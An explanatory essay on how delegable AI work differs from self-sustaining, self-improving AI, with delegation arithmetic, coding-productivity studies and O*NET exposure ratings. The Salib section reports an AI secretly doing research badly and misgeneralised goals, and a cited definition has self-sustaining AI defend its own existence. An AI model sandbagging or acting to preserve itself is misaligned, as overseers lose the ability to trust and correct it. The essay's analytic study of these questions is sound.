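# The gap between work that can be delegated to AI and AI that can sustain itself

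## What it means to delegate a task, and what it means for AI to sustain itself

Delegating a task to AI means handing over the whole task, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's complaint, and getting back a result. The AI that does this work is usually an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal someone gave it. Someone has to choose the task and judge the result, and many others operate the power stations, data centres and chip factories that the agent needs to keep running. A self-sustaining AI could keep itself running and make more copies of itself even if all people were gone.

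AI can do work that people delegate to it while still depending on people to keep it running. An AI that answers a shop's customers may save the shop thousands of hours a year, but it stops when the power fails. An AI that could sustain itself without people would have to be able to repair the power station. Some forecasters think the gap between the two is small, because an AI that could take on delegated work in general could also do AI research, improve itself and soon manage without people. Others expect AI to keep needing people for decades.

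*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent dispute over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive to differences in what forecasters mean by it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time they forecast. Both delegation and self-sustaining AI therefore need testable definitions.

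### When a task is worth delegating

A task is delegable when handing it to AI saves human time, including the time spent checking results and redoing failures. Suppose a person needs h hours to do the task, checking the AI's result takes v hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. Someone who delegates always spends v hours checking and, with probability 1 − p, spends another h hours doing the task themselves. The expected human time is v + (1 − p)h, which is less than h exactly when ph > v.

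If a task takes a person four hours, checking the AI's work takes half an hour, and the AI succeeds half the time, expected human time falls from 4 hours to 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. On roughly half of the tasks, though, the AI fails and the person spends half an hour more than if they had not delegated. The break-even success rate is v/h, here 12.5%, so an AI that fails seven times in eight would neither save nor lose time on average. This rate is low because checking takes much less time than doing the task.

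*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on assignments from 44 occupations, used the same formula with the model's running time added. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so the success rate needed to break even was near 27%. Reviewers preferred the work of the older model GPT-4o to an expert's only 12.5% of the time, and delegating to it would have slowed the experts down. Delegating to o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have roughly broken even, and delegating to GPT-5, at 39%, would have made the work 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewing them and redoing the inadequate ones took up nearly all the time saved.

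If the AI's first attempt fails, a person can also ask again instead of doing the task by hand. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected checking time before an acceptable result is v/p, or one hour in the example. Since v/p is less than h exactly when ph exceeds v, retrying increases the savings without changing the threshold. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues put the speedup with unlimited retries at 1.39. Assuming independence favors the AI, though, because if it cannot do a particular task at all, each retry only adds another half hour of checking.

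The business professor Ethan Mollick gives a more favourable example in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, with a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check and that the AI has a 72% chance of doing successfully. The formula gives just under three hours of expected work, a saving of about four hours before any time spent writing instructions (Mollick's own figure for the saving is three). His main point is that p and v depend on the person delegating as well as on the AI. An expert writes clearer instructions, which raises p, and spots a bad result sooner, which lowers v. Delegating the same task can therefore save time for a senior accountant but not for a trainee.

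### When checks miss errors, or nobody checks

The rule depends on convenient assumptions: that the check catches every error, that running the AI costs almost nothing, and that the person who redoes the work gets it right. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their version also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The inequality applies only to checked work. Setting v to zero for unchecked work would make it hold for any AI that ever succeeds, because it leaves out the time needed to fix failures that nobody caught. If each of those failures takes c hours to fix later, unchecked delegation takes (1 − p)c hours on average, compared with v + (1 − p)h with a perfect check. Skipping the check therefore saves time only when the failure rate is below v/(c − h). If a failure in the four-hour task takes 24 hours to fix later, that limit is 0.5/20, or 2.5%. At success rates between 12.5%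 and 97.5%, this task is worth delegating, but a person still has to check the result. Only above 97.5% is it worth skipping the check.

Real checks find more errors the longer they last. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this and derives a similar threshold. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if missed, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Inspecting the AI can't establish that its error rate is this low. Establishing it with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts of the same kind of work without a single error. Until the AI reaches that threshold, a sensible checker in Lijo's model lets errors through at a constant rate whatever the AI's quality, so a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the rate of errors in the finished work. As long as somebody spends v hours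 checking, even a perfect AI cannot speed the work up more than h/v times, which is eightfold in the example above.

Misplaced trust makes delegation look better than it is. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. Compared with when it was told the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is weak evidence about offices. But Lijo's method for weighing such errors, which divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, still applies there. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

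Whether delegated work gets checked also depends on who bears the loss from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In its example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating without a check therefore lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. If a check caught every AI error and the worker then attempted those tasks, the success rate would rise to about 91%. A worker who bears little of the loss may still rationally skip the check. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate all of it or none, and a slight improvement in the AI can switch the choice from one to the other. If this is right, delegation of a given task will tend to increase in jumps.

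### Exposed, automated and autonomous

"Delegable" is easy to confuse with related terms such as "exposed" and "automated". For example, the task of replying to refund requests is exposed if a rater judges that AI could make it much faster, even if a clerk still writes every reply with an AI's help. It is automated once a shop has installed a system that does it in place of the clerk. Automation depends on what the shop has done, so a task can be delegable for years before any shop automates it, and a shop can also automate it badly.

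Autonomy is how much an agent decides without asking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists it as one of many features of a delegated task. A request may prescribe each step or let the agent choose its own sub-goals. An agent could work with full autonomy for a day and produce nothing useful, and many delegable tasks need hardly any autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues also hold that delegation involves handing over authority and responsibility, so they consider how easily someone can verify the result and undo it. They observe that where mistakes are serious, the cost of monitoring may make a human the cheaper choice. In the terms used above, this happens when v and c together exceed ph.

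An older use of "delegate" concerns which tasks people want to hand to AI. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), Lubars and Tan explained this preference by people's motivation and trust in the machine, and by the task's difficulty and risk. For example, someone who likes writing their own letters will keep writing them even when delegating them would be more efficient.

### Delegating work in general

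General delegability means that most tasks done at a computer are delegable (the weak sense) or that all of them are (the strong sense).

The two senses parallel two familiar definitions of AGI, which Cotra sets side by side in Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Wikipedia as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both set a higher bar for quality than delegability does, since an AI can be worth using long before it outperforms anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* criticises OpenAI's definition for not specifying which tasks count or how many make a majority. The weak sense of general delegability has the same problem, since an AI might take nine tenths of an office's tasks by number while the remaining tenth fills half of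 the staff's hours.

Whether a forecast includes AI research depends on which sense the forecaster means. The strong sense includes it, because designing an experiment and writing the code that trains a model are done at a computer. The weak sense allows exceptions, and AI research could be one of them.

### Self-improving and self-sustaining AI

Self-improving AI can carry out, without people, the research that produces better AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this Recursive AI and defines it as covering the whole cycle of research and development. Cotra's version could in principle be measured: if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. Delegable research falls well short of this. A researcher will gladly delegate experiments to an agent that succeeds half the time, but must still find out which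 experiments succeeded.

Self-improvement does not make an AI independent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines autonomous self-improvement as AI doing much of the work of generating, testing and installing successive improvements, under limited human direction. It adds that this process may still run on human infrastructure and resources. For example, an AI could redesign itself every month and still depend on people for electricity.

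Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a test of AI independence in a post on X. By his definition, as Coinlive reported it, an AI is AGI if it could continue civilization on its own after all humans suddenly disappeared and it had robot bodies. Buterin conceded that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured the difference people sense between a tool that constantly needs human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

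Cotra's definition, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, starts from the same thought experiment. She uses the term "self-sufficient" for a population of AI systems, together with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Buterin's test assumes the AI has robot bodies, while Cotra's requires it to have them already or be able to build them before the power fails. An AI that was capable of running every power station but had never been allowed to operate one might pass Buterin's test and fail hers. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

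Her definition covers copying and deliberately omits improvement to keep the threshold minimal. But copying "indefinitely" would still require some improvement, because a population that grew for long would exhaust its first mines and energy sources and need new technology to replace them. Hendrycks and colleagues require more from the start, since their Self-Sustaining AI must also acquire resources and defend its own existence.

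Dependence also comes in degrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests measuring it by how many people an AI population of a given size requires. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She also expects an ambiguous period when robots and AIs do most of the work, a few people still help here and there, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

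### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A later post in Planned Obsolescence uses two thought experiments to divide each sector's path to independence into stages. The first is to remove all the people from the sector and see how much output falls. The second is to put the people back and remove the machines.

Cotra estimates that removing machines from farming would cut yields by well over 90%. Removing people would cut them by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Subtracting the machines' contribution from the whole therefore doesn't show how much they depend on people, and AI could do 90% of the work yet achieve nothing by itself.

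Adequacy is the point at which AI would still make some progress without people, however slow and wasteful. Parity is the point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, though people may still be much better at important parts of the work. Cotra places her 25% test for AI research somewhat beyond parity. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached this point. Computers alone win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people, and a human partner avoids doing harm only by accepting every move the computer chooses. Buterin also uses chess to illustrate the stage beyond his AGI at which people in the loop add nothing.

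Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which she takes to include everything from chip factories to power plants. Self-improving AI falls under research. Self-sustaining AI falls under production and requires at least adequacy there, though bare adequacy might not be enough. If robots made chips more slowly than existing chips wore out, the AI population would shrink even though output was above zero.

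### Three ways to measure the band

People can delegate some work to AI before it can sustain itself, and one can measure this gap by share of tasks, task length or calendar time.

The most direct measure is the share of all tasks done at a computer that people can delegate while AI still depends on them. This share varies depending on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages. A high share does not necessarily mean that AI is close to sustaining itself. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many physical jobs while people do the rest, and an AI population that still needs people for the last 1% of the work of supplying its ore is not self-sustaining.

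A task's difficulty can be measured by h, the hours a human expert would need to do it. Longer tasks usually have a lower probability of success, p, and past some length the expected time saved, ph, is less than the time needed to check the work. For an AI that sustains itself, the task never ends. An agent that completed a day's work correctly 99% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without a failed day. It could survive failed days if it noticed and repaired its own mistakes, but people do that job when they check delegated work.

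Measured in calendar time, the gap runs from the year of general delegability to the year in which AI could sustain itself. It starts earlier under the weak sense of delegation than under the strong one, so two forecasters who agree about every future event can still report gaps of different lengths. Different measures of the gap can also disagree. Suppose that 95% of computer tasks became delegable in one year and that AI was running its own mines and power stations two years later. The gap would include nearly every kind of office work but last only two years.

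## The argument that general delegation implies self-improvement

Forecasters who expect self-sustaining AI to follow soon after general delegation rely on five premises:

1. An AI to which people can delegate work in general can do nearly any task of a remote worker.
2. AI research consists of such tasks.
3. An AI that can do each task in a job can do the whole job without people.
4. The AI that comes out of this research is better at research, and by enough for the process to continue.
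5. Such an AI soon runs everything it depends on, including chip factories and power stations.

If all five hold, the gap between delegable work and self-sustaining AI is short. If one fails, people could delegate nearly all office work to AI for a long time while AI still depended on them.

The core of the argument dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Delegation requires a far less capable machine than the one Good assumed.

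In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats AI research as a collection of tasks, such as testing a new algorithm or training method, and expects each task that AI takes over to speed up work on the others. The system of tools and researchers can then improve itself without any single machine being able to do everything. Drexler expects fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but thinks that automating fairly narrow searches could greatly accelerate progress.

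### Whether "general" includes AI research

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed when AI could replace a remote worker. Besiroglu said the answer depended on whether the AI had to do "literally everything" people can do remotely or just most of it. These are the strong and weak senses of general delegability, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on which one is used.

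The strong sense leaves out only physical work, so the step to AI research is nearly true by definition. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. A researcher can watch a training run from home, but keeping a large computer cluster healthy sometimes requires someone to replace a failed part in person.

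However, a step that is true by definition doesn't help with forecasting. To know that AI can take on every computer task, a forecaster must already know that it can take on the tasks in AI research. Seeing AI get better at handling contracts and customer complaints would not establish that it can do AI research.

Under the weak sense, the step can fail because AI researchers do a tiny fraction of the world's computer work. If AI could take on 95% of that work, the other 5% could still include all of AI research. It might well, because research involves many tasks that are hard for AI. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small, old language model, which benchmarks can test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

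Some of the tasks AI can't do may not matter for self-improvement. For example, human researchers write memos to tell each other what they found, but AIs that share information in other ways might never need to. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI must take over to start an intelligence explosion, and forecasting one from a list of tasks would require knowing this.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that research will be among the last jobs AI takes over completely. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), they reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks did. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples or directing a long study. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an AI able to take over research entirely could also take over most other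 jobs, and that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs first.

Erdil and Barnett infer that an AI able to do research could also do general work. The delegation argument is the converse, that an AI able to do general work could also do research. If both are right, the two abilities arrive together. If only Erdil and Barnett are right, people can for a while delegate most work to an AI that cannot improve itself.

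Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, however, because AI researchers don't handle toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs either physical presence or complex computer use. For AI research, their case depends mainly on computer use, long projects and coordination with other people. An AI needs the same abilities to take on office work in general. Their argument therefore distinguishes office work from biology much better than from AI research.

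### From single tasks to the whole job

Even if people can delegate every task in AI research, AI might not be able to do the research on its own, because a person may still need to check the results. An AI that succeeds one time in five can be worth using if a person checks its work. A laboratory with only such AIs would produce four failures for every success and have no person to identify the successes.

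Checking is also a task done at a computer, so under the strong sense people could delegate that too, but someone would then have to check the checker. If each check takes an eighth as long as the work it covers, four hours of work need a 30-minute check, that check needs one of just under four minutes, and the next takes less than half a minute. The time people spend shrinks quickly with each check they delegate, but it reaches zero only when they stop checking.

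The arithmetic of speed has the same feature. Let f be the share of a job's working time that goes on tasks AI can take over, and let s be how many times faster AI does them. The job then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9, an AI that works ten times as fast as a person makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and one that works a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed tenfold, because people still need a tenth of the original time for their part. Raising f to 0.99 lifts the limit to a hundredfold, but at either value output falls to zero if the people leave.

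A large speed-up is therefore poor evidence that AI could manage alone. That depends on whether the job can go on at all without the tasks people still do. If the last 1% is memo writing, research without people might be a little worse. But if it is deciding which experiments are worth running, research might continue while achieving very little, which would put AI at or below what Cotra calls adequacy.

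Errors are a further difficulty because a whole job takes many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete 20 steps without an error 36% of the time (0.95^20), and 100 steps only 0.6% of the time.

If the agent immediately catches and fixes four in five of its errors, only one step in a hundred stays wrong, and its chance of getting through 20 steps rises to 82%. Over 100 steps the chance still falls to 37%, because the errors missed when each step is checked once continue to add up.

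An agent can keep errors from accumulating by going back over old work. Suppose it makes a new error on 5% of steps, but at every step has a 25% chance of finding and fixing each existing error. The average number of errors then levels off at 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, however long the job lasts, and the work is free of errors about 82% of the time. Human organisations can survive their own mistakes in the same way, as long as no single mistake is fatal before somebody finds it.

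This only works if the agent has some chance of finding every error. An agent that has misunderstood its goal will probably overlook the same mistake each time it checks its work. If one error in a hundred is invisible to the agent, such errors build up at a rate of one every 2,000 steps. Occasional checks by a person may be enough to catch them, and removing those checks could ruin a project that had seemed to run by itself. These blind spots may therefore matter more than the agent's overall error rate.

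### What happened when programmers delegated their coding

Programming is a good place to test whether AI that can do individual tasks can also do whole jobs. Programmers adopted AI early, and their work passes through stages that researchers can measure separately.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers in the same calendar week one year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. Together they raised the number of commits, the small sets of changes that programmers record, by 180%.

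The gain shrank at each later stage. Lines of code rose 17-fold, commits 2.8-fold, and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) 2.5-fold. The number of projects a developer worked on rose 1.5-fold, and releases (finished versions that users can install) only 1.3-fold. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

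Some of this decline comes from how Demirer and colleagues measured it. Coding agents write wordier code, which inflates the line count. The 30% gain in releases also includes nothing from unattended agents, because those agents could not publish releases themselves. Even so, the drop from pull requests to releases is large, and they attribute it to the fact that people still have to review, combine and publish the code.

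In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with a fixed amount of human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how heavily the stage relies on the earlier output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The stage's output can then rise by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), however large A becomes. With θ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.2.

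This factor of 2.2 is far below the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law gives for f = 0.9. Amdahl's law assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, while this calculation leaves them where they are. Real firms do move people, so they should do better than 2.2, and some of the shortfall in releases may disappear as they reorganise. The model cannot show whether AI could do without reviewers, because it assumes that unreviewed output counts as zero unless AI needs no review at all.

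*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result at a single software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the request, and a typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper estimates AI's contribution at a factor of 1.46, so AI accounts for only part of the increase. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

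The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain in pull requests, and that gain shrank only at the release stage. He and colleagues did not count releases, so the company may have doubled its merged code while releasing only slightly more software.

He and colleagues' most useful evidence on working without people is about code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and the company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that at least one human reviewer looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while reversals stayed flat.

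This suggests that AI can take over part of the work of catching errors, as it would have to on a long job without people. But counting reversals misses defects that surface slowly and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it set no limit on how much AI its engineers could use. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by only about 12% in code repositories the company had created before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. He and colleagues could not distinguish the smaller increase from no change. Human developers also still decided what to build at every stage.

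The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep such a role. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, people may stay involved, even in some jobs that AI could do alone, because firms and regulators want them there. AI's dependence on people would then be partly a choice, and how long it lasted would be hard to predict from measurements of what AI can do.

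### Whether better AI keeps getting better

Even if AI did all AI research, each generation would have to improve the next by enough to keep the process going. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this would happen, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. They point out that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year. These similar growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but they don't show how far clever researchers could make up for running fewer experiments.

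Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If ideas and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other, they argue, improvement through software alone would stop short of tenfold. The formula above gives a similar limit. With σ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, unlimited research effort on a fixed stock of computers would raise output about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and a value of 1 or more would remove the limit.

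Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers what looks like a proof that improvement would continue. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by their energy use. Chojecki's version ranks AI from level 0 (fixed scripts) to level 5 (superintelligence), using ten scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as planning, memory and self-revision. His theorem states that a system at level 3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach level 4 (full AGI) and then level 5 in finite time.

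Chojecki's assumptions already contain most of his conclusion. He assumes that every score below its threshold rises by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources spent. If the planning score has to rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it will get there within 20 units. He assumes the same steady growth for the margin by which the system beats human experts. He also assumes that resources keep flowing, that the system keeps working as the software around it changes, and that useful innovations keep coming. People who doubt the intelligence explosion expect returns to diminish or computing power to run short, and these assumptions rule out both.

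Chojecki's remaining assumption, about the speed of improvement, cannot hold as he states it. He converts the system's rate of improvement into an index k that always stays below 1. He then assumes that, at every later level of spending R,

dk/dR ≥ a(1 − k)^β,

where a is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. Write u for 1 − k, the distance still to go, and u₀ for its value at the start, when spending is R₀. Integrating gives

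u^(1−β) ≤ u₀^(1−β) − a(1 − β)(R − R₀).

The right-hand side falls to zero after a finite amount of spending, which would force k to reach 1. With a = 0.1, β = 0.5 and k starting at 0.5, this happens after about 14 units of spending. Since k can never reach 1, no system can meet the theorem's conditions. Requiring the inequality only up to some value of k below 1 might remove the contradiction, but the theorem would still assume most of its conclusion.

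The theorem also doesn't help the delegation argument because it doesn't cover how a system gets from level 1 to level 3. To reach level 3, a system must already be improving itself at a set rate in several domains, and it must be able to find and install new tools on its own. Much delegable work needs only a level 1 agent, which can carry out bounded tasks with a few tools and has a self-revision score of zero.

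### Being able to improve and wanting to

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) grants that AI may become able to improve itself but doubts that it would. He writes of AI's wants and fears as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and his argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings.

An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as people who build AI. The successor may pursue a different goal and treat its maker as a competitor for resources. Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't be enough, because AI often learns a goal that only correlated with the objective during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to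 value the keys themselves.

Exact copies might not be safe either. If training has taught an AI to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, a copy with the same goal is a rival. This would matter for self-sustaining AI as well as self-improving AI, since a self-sustaining population has to keep making copies.

Whether such worries would stop an AI depends on whether it recognises the danger before it learns how to pass on its goals reliably. If it does, it has reason to stop improving itself until it has learned how. Otherwise, it can improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is much easier, so he predicts that progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

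That condition limits what Salib's argument can show about delegated research. A company that delegates AI research already wants better AI, so the AI doing the research doesn't have to. The AI's reluctance would slow the work only if it could refuse or secretly do the work badly. Salib's argument also applies only to an AI with lasting goals that a successor could threaten. Drexler thinks AI development doesn't need such agents, because separate systems could each do a bounded task, such as testing a training method, and have no stake in what replaces them.

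Salib's argument is stronger once people no longer direct the AI. An AI workforce might improve AI every month because a company asked it to, then stop once the company was gone because it had the skills for self-improvement but no motive of its own.

### From research to power stations

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sums up the usual story as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". In this story, AI research speeds up while people still run the factories, and the resulting AI then takes over the factories too.

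Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to come before the automation of research and to matter more. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies that sell AI should therefore earn far more from ordinary work than from research. This is a good reason to expect widespread delegation of ordinary work, but a weaker reason to expect the automation of AI research to come later. An AI company can automate its own research without finding customers, and competition with other AI companies gives it a strong motive to do so.

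The point about computing power is harder to answer. If better AI requires many more experiments, it requires many more chips. AI could speed up the supply of chips only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and the industries that supply it. AI would then have to run much of what it depends on before self-improvement could go very far, whereas in the usual story self-improvement comes first. The gap between delegable work and self-sustaining AI would last at least as long as it takes to automate a large part of heavy industry, while people in those industries delegated more and more work to AI.

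If ideas can largely replace experiments, research could get far ahead of industry. AI might then design better chip factories than any engineer could, while people still built and operated them. Chojecki's scale allows for this, because a software-only system can count as superintelligent without a score for physical action.

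## Tasks that AI could speed up: the exposure studies

How close people are to delegating work in general depends on what share of their tasks AI can take on, and the broadest estimates of that share come from exposure studies. Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that splits about 900 to 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. People or language models judge whether AI could halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering the quality. Researchers average these ratings for each occupation and use employment figures to estimate how many workers are exposed.

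Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, introduced the rating scale that most later studies use. It has three main classes:

- E0: a chatbot would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of it could. A fourth class, E3, covers tasks that need AI to handle images, and the study counts it as part of E2.

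Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

### Rating a bookkeeping clerk

O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, 13 core and 15 supplemental. The ratings below apply the 2023 definitions to the core tasks. They are illustrative, and another rater could reasonably disagree with several.

| Core task | Rating | Reason |
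|---|---|---|
| Record and analyse data in accounting software | E2 | The chatbot needs a connection to the software |
| Check postings and documents for errors | E2 | It needs access to the records |
| Comply with policies and regulations | E0 | This is a duty within every task, with no time of its own to save |
| Operate calculators, typewriters and copiers | E0 | The clerk works these machines by hand |
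| Receive and bank cash and cheques | E0 | Someone has to handle the money |
| Code documents by company procedure | E1 | The clerk can paste in a batch of entries and the list of codes |
| Calculate interest, balances and discounts | E2 | Software could take the figures straight from the records |
| Reconcile records and report discrepancies | E2 | The chatbot needs both sets of records |
| File, answer telephones, write routine letters | E2 | A chatbot alone speeds up only the letters |
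| Look up accounts to answer questions | E2 | It needs access to the accounts |
| Classify and summarise financial data | E2 | The results have to go into the ledger |
| Debit, credit and total accounts | E2 | It needs permission to change the accounts |
| Match order forms with invoices | E2 | It needs both files and a place to record the match |

Among the supplemental tasks, preparing bank deposits is E0 because it includes sending off the cash. Compiling budgets and compiling financial reports are E1, since the clerk can paste in figures and get back a draft. The other 12, which include payroll, tax forms and inventory records, are E2.

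That makes four tasks in E0, three in E1 and 21 in E2. A chatbot alone could speed up 11% of the clerk's tasks, and a chatbot with added software could speed up 86%. The usual summary score, β, counts each E2 task as half:

β = (3 + 0.5 × 21)/28 ≈ 0.48.

This is a plain average over tasks, as in Frank and Javadian Sabet's *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, which would lower the clerk's score slightly, to 0.46. Neither average measures the hours AI would save, because a task that fills the morning can count the same as one that takes five minutes.

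The score also doesn't measure how much of the job a clerk could hand over, because one with faster software might still have to confirm every match between an order and an invoice. Such checks are a large part of what employers want from a clerk. Checking figures ranks second in importance among a clerk's core tasks, and 81% of the clerks surveyed for O\*NET OnLine called exactness extremely important.

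Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, criticises exposure measures for not distinguishing whether the human produces the work or judges it. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET by how much the worker produces a first version (execution) or judges whether one is correct (evaluation). In an audit of 200 tasks, the execution scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, though the coders disagreed a good deal with each other. In the terms used earlier, an AI that takes over execution leaves people with the checking time v. Gan also raises the untested possibility that people learn to judge work by doing it, in which case delegating execution would eventually reduce the number of people able to check it.

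### What the 2023 ratings showed

Eloundou and colleagues put about 15% of tasks across the American economy in E1. Adding E2 raised the share to 47% according to human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. By the β score, 19% of workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. Most of this exposure depended on software that nobody had yet built. When the human raters considered a chatbot without extra software, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed.

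Human raters and GPT-4 separately arrived at the 15% figure but mostly chose different tasks, so their matching totals give the figure less support than they appear to. They agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 80.8% of the time, while two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that the human raters chose. They agreed much better on which tasks belonged in either E1 or E2, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.22 for E1 alone.

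Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They also acknowledge that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs can't be broken down into tasks the way O\*NET assumes. A list of tasks may leave out unwritten knowledge that people need to do the job.

### New ratings for the AI of 2026

Many studies still use the 2023 scores, which describe models from early that year. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 tasks again. The models had to imagine an AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs with the worker's permission. In the main version, each model also received recent news and research about AI and a description of working conditions in the occupation. It had to split each task into parts and rate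 the task by the part that takes up most of the time.

The scores moved in both directions over three years. GPT-4 had put 13.5% of tasks in E1, which covers what AI could do immediately, and six of the seven new models put more there. GPT-4 had also put 41.4% in E2 or E3, which depend on software that someone might build later, compared with only 12% to 24% for the new models. The average β therefore fell from 0.35 to 0.31.

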